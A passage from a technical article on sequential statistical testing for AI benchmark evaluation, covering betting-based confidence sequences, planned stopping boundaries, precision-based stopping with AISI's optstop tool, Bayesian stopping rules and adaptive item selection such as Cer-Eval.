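Suppose the evaluator stops as soon as the stake reaches 40, or after a million items if it hasn't by then. The average stake at stopping is at most 1. If more than one evaluation in 40 reached a stake of 40, the average would exceed 1, so at most one in 40 can reach it. The same argument holds for any limit on the number of items. The chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α, which is Ville's inequality. For an allowance of 2.5%, the evaluator certifies the model when the stake reaches 40.

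How long this takes depends on how fast the logarithm of the stake grows. For a model at 85%, it grows by 0.00838 per item on average and has to reach ln 40, or 3.69, which takes about 440 items. A model at 90% needs about 143 items. Wald's test averages only 358 items for a model at 85%, mainly because it refuses to certify a tenth of such models and stops testing them at that point. Here the evaluator never has to refuse, so a model with unlucky early results can still be certified.

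For the lucky model from earlier, whose true accuracy is 80%, the stake peaks at 10 at the 400-item look, well below 40.

An evaluator who prefers p-values can report 1 divided by the highest stake so far, which is valid under any stopping rule. At 400 items this p-value would be 0.10, compared with 0.017 from the ordinary one-sided test.

### From bets to intervals

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, turn this test into a confidence sequence by playing a separate game against each possible accuracy (80%, 79%, 78.9% and so on), using the same answers in every game. The interval contains every accuracy whose stake has not yet reached 1/α. If the true accuracy is 80%, the interval excludes it only if the stake in the 80% game ever reaches 1/α, and by Ville's inequality the probability of that is at most α.

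Suppose the evaluator of the lucky model always bets on an accuracy five points above the value under test. After 400 items, with 337 right, the stake has reached 40 for every value below about 78.9%, so the betting interval starts there. The ordinary interval starts at 80.4% and excludes the true accuracy. After 1,000 items, with 808 right, the betting interval on its own would start at 77.0%, but the evaluator may keep the overlap of all the intervals so far, so the lower end stays at 78.9%.

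The method assumes very little. Scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so N-SCORE can use the same kind of bet for partial credit. The answers don't have to be independent, as long as the expected score on the next item, given everything so far, is the same each time. The intervals automatically become narrower when the scores vary little, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas report that their intervals are much narrower than earlier ones that make equally weak assumptions.

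The method needs a small change when the evaluator wants the accuracy on a fixed pool of items. Before each bet, the evaluator recalculates the fair odds from the items that remain. Suppose a model gets exactly 800 of the pool's 1,000 items right, and the evaluator has already seen 337 right answers in 400. The other 600 items then contain 463 right answers, so the fair odds for the next item are based on 77.2% instead of 80%.

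### Choosing how much to bet

The error guarantee holds for any λ small enough that the stake can't become negative, provided the evaluator sets λ before seeing the answer. The test's power depends heavily on λ. An evaluator who bets on a perfect model sets λ to 1.25. Each right answer then multiplies the stake by 1.25, so 17 right answers in a row are enough for a certificate, but a single wrong answer reduces the stake to zero permanently.

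The bet on 85% has a milder version of this problem. The logarithm of the stake grows on average only if the model's true accuracy is above 82.6%. The stake therefore tends to shrink for a model at 82%, and the evaluator may never certify it however many items they run. With a small bet, the evaluator would eventually certify this model but would need more items to certify a good one.

Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, tested values of λ in a simulated trial of a treatment that raises the response rate from 30% to 45%, with 200 patients in each arm. With the theoretically best λ, 0.31, the trial detected the effect 72% of the time, compared with 64% for 0.20, 59% for 0.50 and 12% for 0.10. False positives stayed below the 2.5% allowance throughout. The theoretically best λ makes the logarithm of the stake grow fastest, and the average trial length is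 roughly ln(1/α) divided by that growth rate.

An evaluator who doesn't know the true accuracy can split the stake. Suppose they put a quarter of it on each of four bets, on 82%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and add up the four pots after each item. The total also averages at most 1 for a model at the threshold, so the same inequality applies. It reaches 40 at the latest when one pot gets there alone, having grown 160-fold. The average number of items needed is approximately:

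| True accuracy | Bet on 85% only | Bet on the true accuracy | Stake split four ways (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | may never pass | 2,880 | 3,960 |
| 83% | 2,610 | 1,260 | 1,960 |
| 85% | 440 | 440 | 610 |
| 90% | 143 | 101 | 138 |

When the true accuracy is one of the four values, splitting the stake requires up to 38% more items than betting on that value alone, but it avoids the worst results of a wrong guess. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures. They usually spread the stake over a continuous range of values instead of four, so that some of it is always close to the true accuracy.

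Alternatively, the evaluator can update their estimate of the model's accuracy after each answer and use it to set the next bet. After 168 right answers out of 200, they bet as if the accuracy were 84%, which makes λ 0.25. If the estimate falls to 80% or below, they bet nothing. This is valid because each bet uses only earlier answers. Choosing λ afterwards to give the largest final stake would be invalid, since it is another way of picking the luckiest result.

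### The price in the running example

The bet on 85% gives a simple boundary: the model passes once its correct answers reach 10.6 plus 82.6% of the items so far. An evaluator with five looks can compare it directly with the planned boundaries:

| Items | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Bet on 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 174 | 186 | 176 |
| 400 | 340 | 346 | 341 |
| 600 | 504 | 506 | 507 |
| 800 | 668 | 666 | 672 |
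| 1,000 | 831 | 826 | 837 |

The betting rule is stricter than Pocock's at every look, so with this schedule it never certifies a model sooner. It certifies a model with 85% accuracy about 91% of the time, compared with 96% for Pocock's boundary and 98% for O'Brien–Fleming. Its false certification rate is only about 1%, less than half the allowed rate. This is because the stake can rise past 40 and fall back between looks without triggering certification, and when it is above 40 at a look, it is often far above.

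Checking after every item removes most of this waste. The chance of certifying a model with 85% accuracy within 1,000 items rises to about 94%, and the false certification rate to about 2.3%. The average number of items falls to about 425, fewer than the 500 that Pocock's boundary needs with five looks. A model with 83% accuracy still passes only about 49% of the time, compared with 55% under Pocock and 67% under O'Brien–Fleming.

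For an evaluator who wants an interval at every look instead of a verdict, the cost is easier to state in standard errors. Bax and colleagues give the formula for a common anytime-valid method, which spreads the stake over a normal distribution of possible effects. Its cut-off for z is

√((1 + 1/x)(ln(1 + x) + 2 ln(1/α)))

where x is the number of items multiplied by a constant that the evaluator sets in advance. The cut-off is lowest when x is about 8. If the evaluator sets the constant so that this happens at 1,000 items, a 95% interval extends 3.03 standard errors either way at that point, 3.36 at 200 items and 3.24 at 10,000.

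| Plan | Standard errors either way at the last look | Items for the same margin, relative to one look |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 1.96 | 1 |
| Five looks, Pocock | 2.41 | 1.5 |
| 139 looks, as in the trial on vision-language models | about 2.84 | 2.1 |
| Any number of looks, set for 1,000 items | 3.03 | 2.4 |

Allowing unlimited looks instead of five planned ones therefore requires nearly 60% more items for the same margin. An evaluator who already plans more than a hundred looks would need only about 14% more items, and would no longer need a schedule or a maximum.

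### Simulated trials

Patra and Jha simulated a district's study of a reading app. An ordinary test at each of 100 looks produced false positives in 37.6% of runs. When the district instead used a mixture e-process and declared an effect only if the e-process reached 20, the threshold for a 5% limit on false positives, the rate fell to 2.2%.

They then gave the app a small real effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The e-process detected it in 21% of the simulated studies by 200 pupils per group, 48% by 400 and 92% by 1,000. A test with a single planned look has 52% power at 200 pupils per group and about 81% at 400, so a district with only 400 pupils per group would lose about 33 percentage points of power by using the e-process. At that size, the mixture's formula requires a z of about 3.2 instead of 1.96. By the same formula, the e-process would need up to roughly 750 pupils per group to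 reach 81% power.

That comparison puts the e-process at a disadvantage, because the single-look test never stops early. Of the simulated studies in which the e-process detected the effect, half had stopped by 390 pupils per group. A group-sequential test with the same maximum sample size would be a fairer comparison, but the simulation didn't include one. Changing how widely the stake was spread made a moderate difference. The detection rate by 1,000 pupils ranged from 89% to 95%, and by 200 pupils it never exceeded 21%.

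Sokolova and Sokolov make the fairer comparison. Their trial had 20 looks, one after every 10 patients per arm, and they calibrated an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary by simulation to an error rate of 2.5%. In 50,000 simulated trials, the boundary detected the effect 86% of the time and the e-process detected it 72% of the time. Both methods used about 140 patients per arm on average. With five looks, the detection rates were 87% for the boundary and 69% for the e-process.

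The gap depended strongly on the size of the effect. In the easiest setting, with response rates of 10% and 30%, both methods almost always succeeded and the gap was about 2 points. With rates of 30% and 40% and five looks, it was 28 points. In a large trial modelled on a real one, with 2,000 patients per arm and a difference in death rates of only 2.8 points, the e-process had 31% power. For a benchmark, this suggests that the gap is negligible for a model far above the threshold and large for one barely above it.

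Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the ranking reverses if researchers check the data after every pair of patients. The e-process then reaches 75%, while the planned boundary supposedly drops to 10%, with an error rate of 4.3%. The planned boundary's result looks like a fault in the calculation. If the first two treated patients respond and the first two control patients don't, the estimated standard error is zero and z is infinite, so the trial crosses any boundary. The chance of this is 4.4% when the treatment is useless and 9.9% when it works, close to the reported 4.3% and 10%. The reported average of 180 patients per arm also fits, because that would be the average if a tenth of trials stopped after two patients per arm and the rest ran to 200.

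The flat-bar argument showed that a correctly calibrated O'Brien–Fleming boundary barely changes as looks are added. Its power in this trial should therefore stay at roughly 86% even with a look after every pair, so the e-process would still be about 11 percentage points behind. Frequent looks narrow the gap, but the study doesn't show that they close it.

### Tests with a deadline

Companies that run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users, have been among the main users of anytime-valid methods because their staff watch the results constantly. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods suit A/B tests badly. A product team at Meta, where the researchers work, has to decide by a fixed date, so a method that reserves part of its error allowance for later wastes that part.

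They designed a group-sequential rule instead. Each day from the fifth onwards, the rule estimates the probability that the test will end in success. It launches the new version if that probability is high enough and abandons the version if the probability is low enough. On about 2,000 past experiments, the rule cut the average length by 43%, from 14 days to 8.0. The estimated error rates were consistent with the targets of at most 10% false positives and at least 80% power. In simulations, the rule averaged 8.2 days, compared with 9.0 for O'Brien–Fleming and 9.4 for Pocock.

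Perini and colleagues left the comparison with anytime-valid methods for a later version of the paper, so the 43% is the gain over a single look on day 14. The argument about waste is sound in principle, but the amount of waste varies. In the running example, a bet on 85% with a check after every item has used over 90% of its allowance by item 1,000. The waste is much larger if the evaluator checks rarely or the deadline is early for the effect they are betting on.

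Unlike anytime-valid methods, the rule also loses its guarantee if a team ignores a signal to abandon an experiment and later launches. The rule keeps the ordinary cut-off on the last day, and early launches add further chances of error, so it relies on abandoning weak experiments to keep the total chance of error within the limit. Perini and colleagues report that experiment owners often wait before acting, and they suggest letting an automated agent enforce the rule.

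### When the extra items are worth it

An anytime-valid evaluator can stop or continue for any reason. They might stop because the money has run out, a manager wants an answer today, or the model looks good. Suppose a model gets 823 of 1,000 items right and 500 more items become available. After a single-look test, the evaluator has no allowance left for another look. With the bet on 85%, the stake is at 0.36 and the evaluator can carry on. To be certified, the model would need to get 427 of the next 500 right, or 85.4%, compared with 82.3% so far.

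If the number of items and the timing of the looks are known in advance, a group-sequential test is nearly always better, and alpha spending allows for looks that come a little early or late. Sokolova and Sokolov likewise recommend planned boundaries as the default when the schedule is fixed. They see a case for e-processes when unplanned looks are likely or when someone may want to extend the study after seeing the results. In AI evaluation, e-processes would suit a team that tests a model continuously as new items arrive, or a public dashboard whose readers can stop and draw conclusions at any time.

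An evaluator can keep to a stopping schedule, but it is hard to hold a developer to one when the developer can watch the running score and withdraw the model or pay for more items. An anytime-valid certificate doesn't depend on knowing what the developer would have done.

The evaluator must keep all the evidence. If the stake is 0.36 after one round of testing, the evaluator can carry it into a second round, but resetting it to 1 gives the model another 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Running several betting strategies side by side and reporting whichever reaches 40 first also gives the model extra chances to pass by luck, unless the evaluator divided one stake among them at the start.

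## Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator who only wants to report a score to within a few points can stop testing once the 95% interval is narrower than a chosen width. Arviv and colleagues did this with intervals widened to account for checking the results repeatedly. The ordinary interval needs far fewer items and loses little coverage for a model of middling accuracy, but its coverage can fall far below 95% for a model that is nearly always right.

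### Why width is a safer signal than the score

Suppose the evaluator in the running example wants a margin of 3 points either way. The ordinary margin is 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). An evaluator waiting for a favourable result would have certified the lucky model from earlier after 400 items, but the margin was still 3.6 points, so an evaluator waiting for precision continues. At 600 items the margin is 3.04 points, which is slightly too wide. At 800 it is 2.7 points, and the evaluator stops with an interval from 78.5% to 84.0%, which contains the true accuracy of 80%.

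For normally distributed data, the sample average and the sample variance are independent, so a stopping rule that depends only on the variance can't favour samples whose average is too high. Nordin and Schultzberg (2024), in *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments*, prove a version of this that doesn't require normal data, for experiments that compare a treatment with a control and add participants one at a time. Their proof follows one that Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins published in 1965. As the target margin shrinks, the ratio of the sample size at stopping to the size the experimenter would have chosen knowing the variance approaches 1. The stopping point becomes almost predictable, so the interval behaves like one from a fixed sample and its coverage approaches 95%.

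The theorem describes the limit of very small margins. When answers are scored right or wrong, the approach to that limit is uneven because the variance of the scores, p(1 − p), depends on the accuracy p. Near 50%, the variance hardly changes with the score. Further above 50%, a higher score gives a narrower interval, so testing stops sooner for a model that has been lucky.

In the example, testing stops at 600 items only if the model has at least 499 right answers. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% reaches that count 2.8% of the time, and its interval then always lies wholly above 80%. Otherwise, testing stops at 800 items. Overall coverage is about 94%, close to nominal, but about 4% of intervals lie above the true accuracy and 2% below it. An evaluator who certified the model whenever the interval lay above 80% would therefore wrongly certify it about 4% of the time, which is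 more than the 2.5% allowance but less than the 7% from five looks that each stop on a favourable z.

Nordin and Schultzberg point to another cause of low coverage in small samples, which is that experimenters stop too early when they underestimate the variance but never when they overestimate it. They propose computing an anytime-valid upper limit for the variance, using that limit to decide when to stop, and then reporting an ordinary interval. In simulations with eight kinds of data, coverage was generally a little below the nominal 90% with the simple rule and above 90% with their rule. Stopping on the width of a fully anytime-valid interval gave nearly 100% coverage but required much larger samples.

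The rule also lets the evaluator forecast how many items the run will need. The expected stopping point is p̂(1 − p̂) × (1.96/margin)², which for the lucky model was 574 items at the first look and 650 at the fourth. Nordin and Schultzberg note that an experimenter may abandon a run because the forecast sample size is too expensive, as long as the estimated effect doesn't influence the decision.

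### Models that are nearly always right

The ordinary margin of error is zero when the answers so far are all right (p̂ = 1) or all wrong (p̂ = 0). An evaluator who checked it after every item would therefore stop after the first one and report an accuracy of 100% or 0% with no uncertainty. Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei (2017), in *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials*, trace the problem to the normal approximation, which is poor when the expected number of right or wrong answers is small.

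Waiting for 200 items is of limited help. A model with 99.5% accuracy has a 37% chance of getting all 200 right, and whenever it does, the evaluator would report an interval that excludes the model's true accuracy.

Better binomial intervals, such as the Wilson interval introduced earlier, solve most of this. The Clopper–Pearson interval works the same way but uses exact binomial probabilities, and for a fixed sample its coverage never falls below the stated level. Neither has zero width after a perfect run: for 200 right answers out of 200, both run from about 98% to 100%. Here is the coverage of each when the evaluator looks every 200 items and stops once the interval is at most 5 points wide:

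| True accuracy | Ordinary | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| 99% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| 99.5% | 63% | 92% | 98% |

When true accuracy is 80%, coverage for all three intervals stays within half a point of 95%, because nearly every evaluation runs to the 1,000-item limit. The better intervals also have a built-in minimum sample size. Even when every answer is right, the Clopper–Pearson interval takes 72 items to narrow to 5 points wide, and the Wilson interval takes 73.

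Another remedy is to report the target margin instead of the computed one, as Chow and Robbins did when they defined their interval as the estimate plus or minus the target. With a target of 2.5 points, the evaluator who has seen 200 right answers out of 200 reports 97.5% to 100%, and coverage for the 99.5% model rises from 63% to nearly 100%. However, this interval is vague for a very good model, since it includes error rates of both 2% and 0.1%.

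The rule still needs a minimum sample size. Chow and Robbins added 1/n to the estimated variance so that it could never be zero. With this target, their change prevents the test from stopping before 79 items if the model makes no errors. But a model with 97% accuracy has a 9% chance of getting the first 79 items all correct, and the reported interval would then miss its true accuracy. If the stopping rule is first checked at 200 items, the chance of having no errors by then is 0.2%.

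None of these fixes guarantees 95% coverage at every accuracy and on every schedule of looks. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) criticises a method by the statistician Franzén for assuming that a fixed-sample interval keeps its confidence level if sampling stops once the interval is narrow enough. An older method by Tanaka does guarantee coverage, but the same paper calls it very conservative.

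Adjusted fixed-width procedures fall between the two. *Multistage Estimation of Bounded-Variable Means* (2008) applies the stopping rule to a Clopper–Pearson interval with an adjustable confidence level. The evaluator can compute the coverage across all true accuracies and raise that level until the lowest coverage is acceptable. Frey proposed a sequential method for a proportion in 2010 that also guarantees at least the stated coverage, according to *Shortest fixed-width confidence intervals for a bounded parameter* (2025). For a plan with five looks, coverage is computed with the same step-by-step binomial calculation that gives Pocock's boundary, so an evaluator can do it for their own schedule in seconds.

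### optstop

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a precision-based stopping tool that works with Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a setting in which the evaluator runs every item several times because a model's answer to the same prompt can vary. The tool can stop repeating an item once the estimate of its success rate is precise enough, and can stop a whole group of items, such as one model on one benchmark, once the estimate of the group's average is precise enough.

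Optstop uses Bayesian credible intervals. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each accuracy is before testing, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. Optstop's default 97% credible interval contains 97% of the posterior probability.

For right-or-wrong scores, each item i has its own success probability θᵢ, with

ln(θᵢ/(1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ

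Here μ sets the general level of performance, σ sets how much items differ, and zᵢ is a standard normal variable for item i. The model estimates all of these together, so the estimate for an item with few answers also uses information from the other items and moves towards the group's average. The accuracy that optstop tracks is the average of the θᵢ.

Testing of a group stops when its interval is narrower than a target width, 5 points in the main tests. A second criterion, which Pilditch calls stabilisation, covers groups that can't reach the target. The tool fits a straight line to the most recent widths and stops when the slope is close to zero and isn't getting steeper. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so its curve always flattens, yet doubling the sample still removes about 30% of the width. *Optimal stopping*, AISI's introduction to the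 tool, therefore goes too far when it describes the data at this point as having "nothing more to tell us". When Pilditch tested this criterion alone, with a much looser slope limit than the default, it saved 75% to 81% of the trials whether the target width was 5 points or half a point. An evaluator should therefore check which criterion ended a run before quoting the target as its precision.

The tool requires a narrower interval for models that almost never succeed. If estimated performance is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In a simulation where the model succeeded on 0.65% of trials, the unadjusted rule stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, while the adjusted rule stopped after 910 with an estimate of 0.8%.

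There is no matching caution near 100%. Pilditch argues that rare failures matter less than rare successes when the question is what a model can do. But a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests is meant to detect rare failures, so the evaluator would do better to score each failure as a 1.

### The three-by-three validation

Pilditch tested three kinds of scoring at three levels of performance. The right-or-wrong tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics (about 5% correct) and GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (50%) and on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU (83%). The other six used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on writing tasks, with output limits of 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens to vary the quality. Each combination had 200 items and ten runs per item, or 2,000 planned trials. (Two science questions failed to load, which left 1,980.) The software ran every trial and recorded where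 it would have stopped. It would have saved these shares of the trials:

| Scoring | Low performance | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 84% | 59% | 77% |
| Ordered categories, 0 to 10 | 75% | 57% | 92% |
| Continuous | 97% | 93% | 95% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the full-run score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

Much of this saving depends on the ten runs per item. An evaluator who runs each of 1,000 items once has no repetitions to cut, and would still need about 980 of them to reach a 95% margin of 2.5 points at 80% accuracy.

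Because the deviations were small, an evaluator who wanted only the full-run score could have come close to it for much less money. This isn't evidence that the rule chose a better sample than chance would, because Pilditch also drew random samples of the same sizes, and their scores came within an average of 1.7 points of the full run for right-or-wrong scoring and 0.3 for continuous scoring. The benefit of optstop is that evaluators didn't have to know those sizes in advance.

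Agreement with the full run also can't reveal an error that both runs share, because they use the same items and the shorter run is part of the longer one. A further analysis paired each item's score in the two runs and found an average difference of 0.0003, but it could only include items that the shorter run had reached, in one case as few as 54 of 200. Pilditch also replayed each dataset in 15 random orders. For right-or-wrong and continuous scores, all 90 intervals contained the full-run score. That is reassuring about the order of the items, but the full-run score is itself an estimate.

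Measuring coverage requires a simulation with a known true accuracy. In Pilditch's simulation, nominal 94% intervals had about 80% coverage for true accuracies between 10% and 90%. The runs had a fixed size, so the stopping rule did not cause the shortfall.

Pilditch attributes the shortfall to small samples and differences between items. The simulation's settings suggest a more specific cause. Each run drew 20, 50 or 100 items at random and simulated ten answers to each. With these settings, half of the variance in a run's average came from which items were drawn and half from variation in the answers. An interval that includes only the variation in the answers is too narrow by a factor of √2, which reduces its coverage from a nominal 94% to about 82%. The reported intervals had an average width of 7.0 points, and the expected width is 7.1 points if they included only the variation in the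 answers and 10.0 if they included both sources.

So the interval seems to describe accuracy on the items in the run, which is what an average of the θᵢ measures, and it may do that well. But it is too narrow to certify accuracy on the wider population of tasks, and more repetitions make this worse because they shrink the interval without adding items. For the 198 science questions, the choice of questions alone could contribute up to 7 points of uncertainty either way, compared with the 2.5 that the target width implies.

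### Does a Bayesian have to correct for looks?

Pilditch's tool makes no correction for the number of looks, relying on the stopping rule principle that the evidence in a set of results does not depend on why sampling ended. The reason is that the probability of seeing certain answers and then stopping equals the probability of the answers given the accuracy, multiplied by the probability of stopping given the answers. The second factor doesn't involve the accuracy, so it cancels when the evaluator computes the posterior.

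The lucky model answered 337 of 400 items correctly. With a uniform prior on its accuracy, the posterior probability that its accuracy exceeds 80% is 98%. This probability is the same whether the evaluator planned to use 400 items or stopped there because the score looked good.

Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, note that the principle fails if the truth influences the stopping time other than through the observed data. For example, researchers might analyse their data because another trial has just reported that the drug works. Pilditch points out that the principle doesn't strictly apply to optstop's decisions about single items, because the prior for those decisions depends on the data. A poor model also makes the posterior unreliable, whatever the stopping rule.

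The objection to the principle is that repeated looks raise the false positive rate. Zhou and Ji consider a treatment with exactly zero effect, in a trial that declares success as soon as the posterior probability of benefit exceeds 95%. With a maximum of 1,000 patients and a weak prior, the false positive rate is 5% for one look, 8% for two, 13% for five, 17% for ten and 39% for a thousand. In the running example, a uniform prior and a threshold of 97.5% give nearly the same cut-offs as z = 1.96, so a model with an accuracy of exactly 80% would be certified about 7% of the time with five looks.

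Both sides are right, because the posterior and the error rate describe different groups of models. The posterior describes the models that have produced a given set of results, provided true accuracies are distributed as the prior assumes, while the error rate describes what happens to models with one particular accuracy.

Zhou and Ji connect the two with a theorem. If the prior matches the real spread of accuracies, and the evaluator certifies only when the posterior probability is at least 97.5%, then at most 2.5% of the certificates are wrong, however many times the evaluator looks at the data. This is because every certified model had at most a 2.5% chance of being below the threshold when the evaluator stopped.

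Suppose 1,000 models really do have accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%. About 800 are below 80%, and the theorem implies that at most about five of these are ever certified, no matter how many looks are taken. Models just below 80% have a much higher chance than 5 in 800 of passing by luck, but there are few of them. The rest are so far below the threshold that extra looks barely raise their chance of passing.

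If developers submit a model only when their own tests put it near 80%, most candidates are close to the threshold, so the uniform prior is badly wrong and the theorem no longer applies. If every candidate is at exactly 80%, about 7% pass, and all their certificates are wrong. A team screening its own models may know their history well enough to defend a prior, but an evaluator certifying other people's models usually doesn't. Those developers also have reasons to exploit any error in the prior, so a limit on false certificates that holds even at the threshold is worth the extra test items.

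The dispute also affects precision targets. Yaacoub and colleagues derive the rule that needs the fewest items on average to reach a fixed interval width, while keeping coverage, averaged over a prior, at the required level. They acknowledge that this rule doesn't guarantee coverage at each accuracy, and they call such a guarantee "particularly desirable in practice". They say it is unclear how to find the best rule under that stricter condition.

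Some Bayesian rules do keep their error rate when the model's accuracy is exactly at the threshold. If the prior gives equal weight to accuracies of exactly 80% and exactly 85%, a posterior probability of 97.5% for 85% means that the likelihood ratio has reached 39. By the betting argument used earlier for confidence sequences, the probability that a model with 80% accuracy ever reaches that ratio is at most 1/39. The uniform prior doesn't guarantee this because it gives no weight to an accuracy of exactly 80%.

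### Calibrating the posterior threshold

When regulators limit false positives, trial designers usually keep the Bayesian rule and adjust it until it meets the limit. According to Zhou and Ji, the designers of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine trial set their posterior thresholds so that the overall false positive rate was 2.5%.

They could adjust the prior instead. In Zhou and Ji's example with five looks, shrinking the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 0.054 lowers the false positive rate from 13% to 5%. This is like adding about 343 imaginary patients with an average effect of zero. The imaginary patients outnumber the real ones at the first look but not at the last, so the cut-off for z falls from 2.7 to 1.9, a milder version of the O'Brien–Fleming pattern.

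He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation*, show how much adjustment the thresholds may need. They redesigned a trial of hydrocortisone for septic shock, with up to 3,800 patients, in 438 ways, varying the number of looks from one to ten and the thresholds for declaring success or futility. With a 99% posterior threshold at every look, and a futility stop if the probability of benefit fell below 10%, the false positive rate rose from 1.0% for one look to 2.3% for three, 3.1% for five and 4.1% for nine. No design had both a false positive rate of at most 2.5% and power of at least 90%.

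They then let the threshold differ between the early looks and the last one. Thresholds of 99.9% at the early looks and 97.7% at the last met both targets with either three or five looks, with about 91% power. If the drug worked as hoped, the five-look version would need 2,972 patients on average. They also varied the death rate without treatment from 15% to 50%, and the highest false positive rate they found was 2.46%.

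With this many patients and a prior this weak, those thresholds correspond to z values of about 3.1 and 2.0, so the calibrated design is nearly a Haybittle–Peto boundary expressed as probabilities. In the running example, with a uniform prior, Pocock's constant cut-off of 2.413 would become a posterior threshold of about 99.2% at every look.

Calibration by simulation requires many simulated trials. The three-look design with the 99% threshold had a true rate of 2.28%, below the 2.5% limit, but estimates from 1,000 simulated trials exceeded the limit in 27 of 100 attempts. He et al. recommend at least 100,000 trials. An evaluator certifying a single accuracy from right-or-wrong scores can use the exact binomial calculation instead.

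## Choosing the next items from the results so far

The rules so far use the results to decide when to stop, and leave the order of the items to chance. An evaluator can also use the results to choose the next item. If a model has got every simple arithmetic question right, the evaluator will learn very little from asking another, and more from asking a question the model could easily get wrong. Picking informative items should therefore give a precise accuracy estimate sooner.

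When the next items are chosen from the results so far, those results affect both how many items are tested and which ones. Confidence sequences and e-processes account for the effect on the number of items, but the versions described so far assume that the expected score on the next item is always the same. That assumption holds when items come in random order, but not when they are chosen from earlier results.

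### Bias, and the weights that remove it

Suppose 80% of the items in a large pool are easy and 20% are hard. A model gets 95% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones right, so its accuracy on the pool is 80%. An evaluator who draws half their items from the hard group will see an average score of 57.5%. An evaluator who increasingly picks easy items will see a score of up to 95%, and could then wrongly certify the model. At 95%, it would pass after about 85 items with the bet on 85% from the earlier section.

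The remedy is to weight each score by the inverse of the probability of selecting that item. Easy items make up 80% of the pool but 50% of the sample, so each counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times. Each hard item counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. The weighted average is then

0.5 × 1.6 × 95% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 20% = 80%

This only works if the evaluator knows the selection probabilities. Someone who picks interesting-looking items by hand has no probabilities to divide by.

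Weighting removes the bias but can add a lot of noise, because a right answer now counts as 1.6 or 0.4 instead of 1. To reduce the noise, the evaluator can predict each score beforehand and apply the weights only to the prediction errors. The estimate is the average prediction over the whole pool plus the average weighted error. If the predictions are 95% for every easy item and 20% for every hard one, these plans are about equally precise:

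| Plan | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 1,000 |
| Half hard items, weights only | 3,700 |
| Random items, with predictions | 440 |
| Half hard items, with predictions | 460 |
| 31% hard items (the best mix), with predictions | 400 |

Nearly all of the saving here comes from the predictions. Choosing items helps more when the model's results on many of them are certain. If the model always got the same 60% of items right and had an even chance on each of the rest, predictions alone would reduce the number of items needed from 1,000 to 625. An evaluator who knew which items were uncertain and ran only those would need 250.

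### Grouping items by predicted difficulty

Cer-Eval, the algorithm that Wang and colleagues developed, sorts the items into groups and spends most of its effort on the groups where results vary. It first represents each item's text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts have similar numbers. After a warm-up sample, it repeats four steps:

1. It gives each item in the pool the result of the most similar item among those already evaluated, and groups the items by these predicted results. It tries several groupings and keeps the one that gives the narrowest interval.
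2. It computes the average score and a margin of error for each group, and combines them in proportion to group size. This has the same effect as inverse-probability weights.
3. It finds the group where one more item would reduce the overall margin most.
4. It evaluates a new item from that group, and stops if the margin has reached the target.

Wang and colleagues report that Cer-Eval uses 20% to 40% fewer items on real benchmarks than running the whole benchmark, but the full run also gives a smaller margin. For all 14,042 MMLU questions, their formula gives a margin of 1.03 points. At a margin 1.5 times as wide, Cer-Eval saved 30% to 40% of the items on MMLU and on the mathematics benchmark MATH. By the same formula, a random sample of fixed size would save 56% at that margin, because it needs 1/1.5² of the items. However, a fixed-size sample requires the evaluator to choose the margin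 in advance, and Cer-Eval doesn't.

Grouping did better in a simulation with three clearly separate groups. There, Cer-Eval saved nearly 60% of 5,000 items at a margin of 2 points, while a fixed random sample would have saved about 25%.

Cer-Eval's guarantee assumes a fixed grouping, supplied in advance, in which no group is too small for its variance. In practice, Cer-Eval learns the groups from the same results that it uses to compute the margins. An item used to train the grouping is its own most similar item, so it goes into the group that matches its own result. One group can then contain only items the model got right, and another only items it got wrong. The variation within each group appears to be zero, and the margin shrinks even if the grouping doesn't help predict results on new items.

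*CELEUS* tests this weakness with artificial data. The probability of an error varied from 10% to 90% between hidden groups of items, but the embeddings were unrelated to it. Cer-Eval stopped when its interval was 5 points wide, and the interval missed the true value in 16.1% of runs, compared with a nominal 5%. The result comes from 50 batches of 1,000 runs, so chance can't explain the gap.

Wang and colleagues saw no misses, but they repeated each simulated setting only 20 times, which is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 14%. Still, the artificial test is deliberately unfavourable, because real embeddings usually carry some information about difficulty. *CELEUS* does not include Cer-Eval in its coverage checks on real benchmarks, so the 16.1% shows that the guarantee can fail, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

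### A signal that stays unbiased

The CELEUS method lets the evaluator choose items freely and corrects for the choice at every step. Instead of betting on the raw score of each new item, it bets on a signal whose average is always the accuracy on the pool. For a pool of N items, the signal is

(right answers so far + predicted right answers among the remaining items) / N + (score − prediction) / (N × q)

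where the score and prediction in the second term belong to the new item, and q is the probability with which the evaluator selected it.

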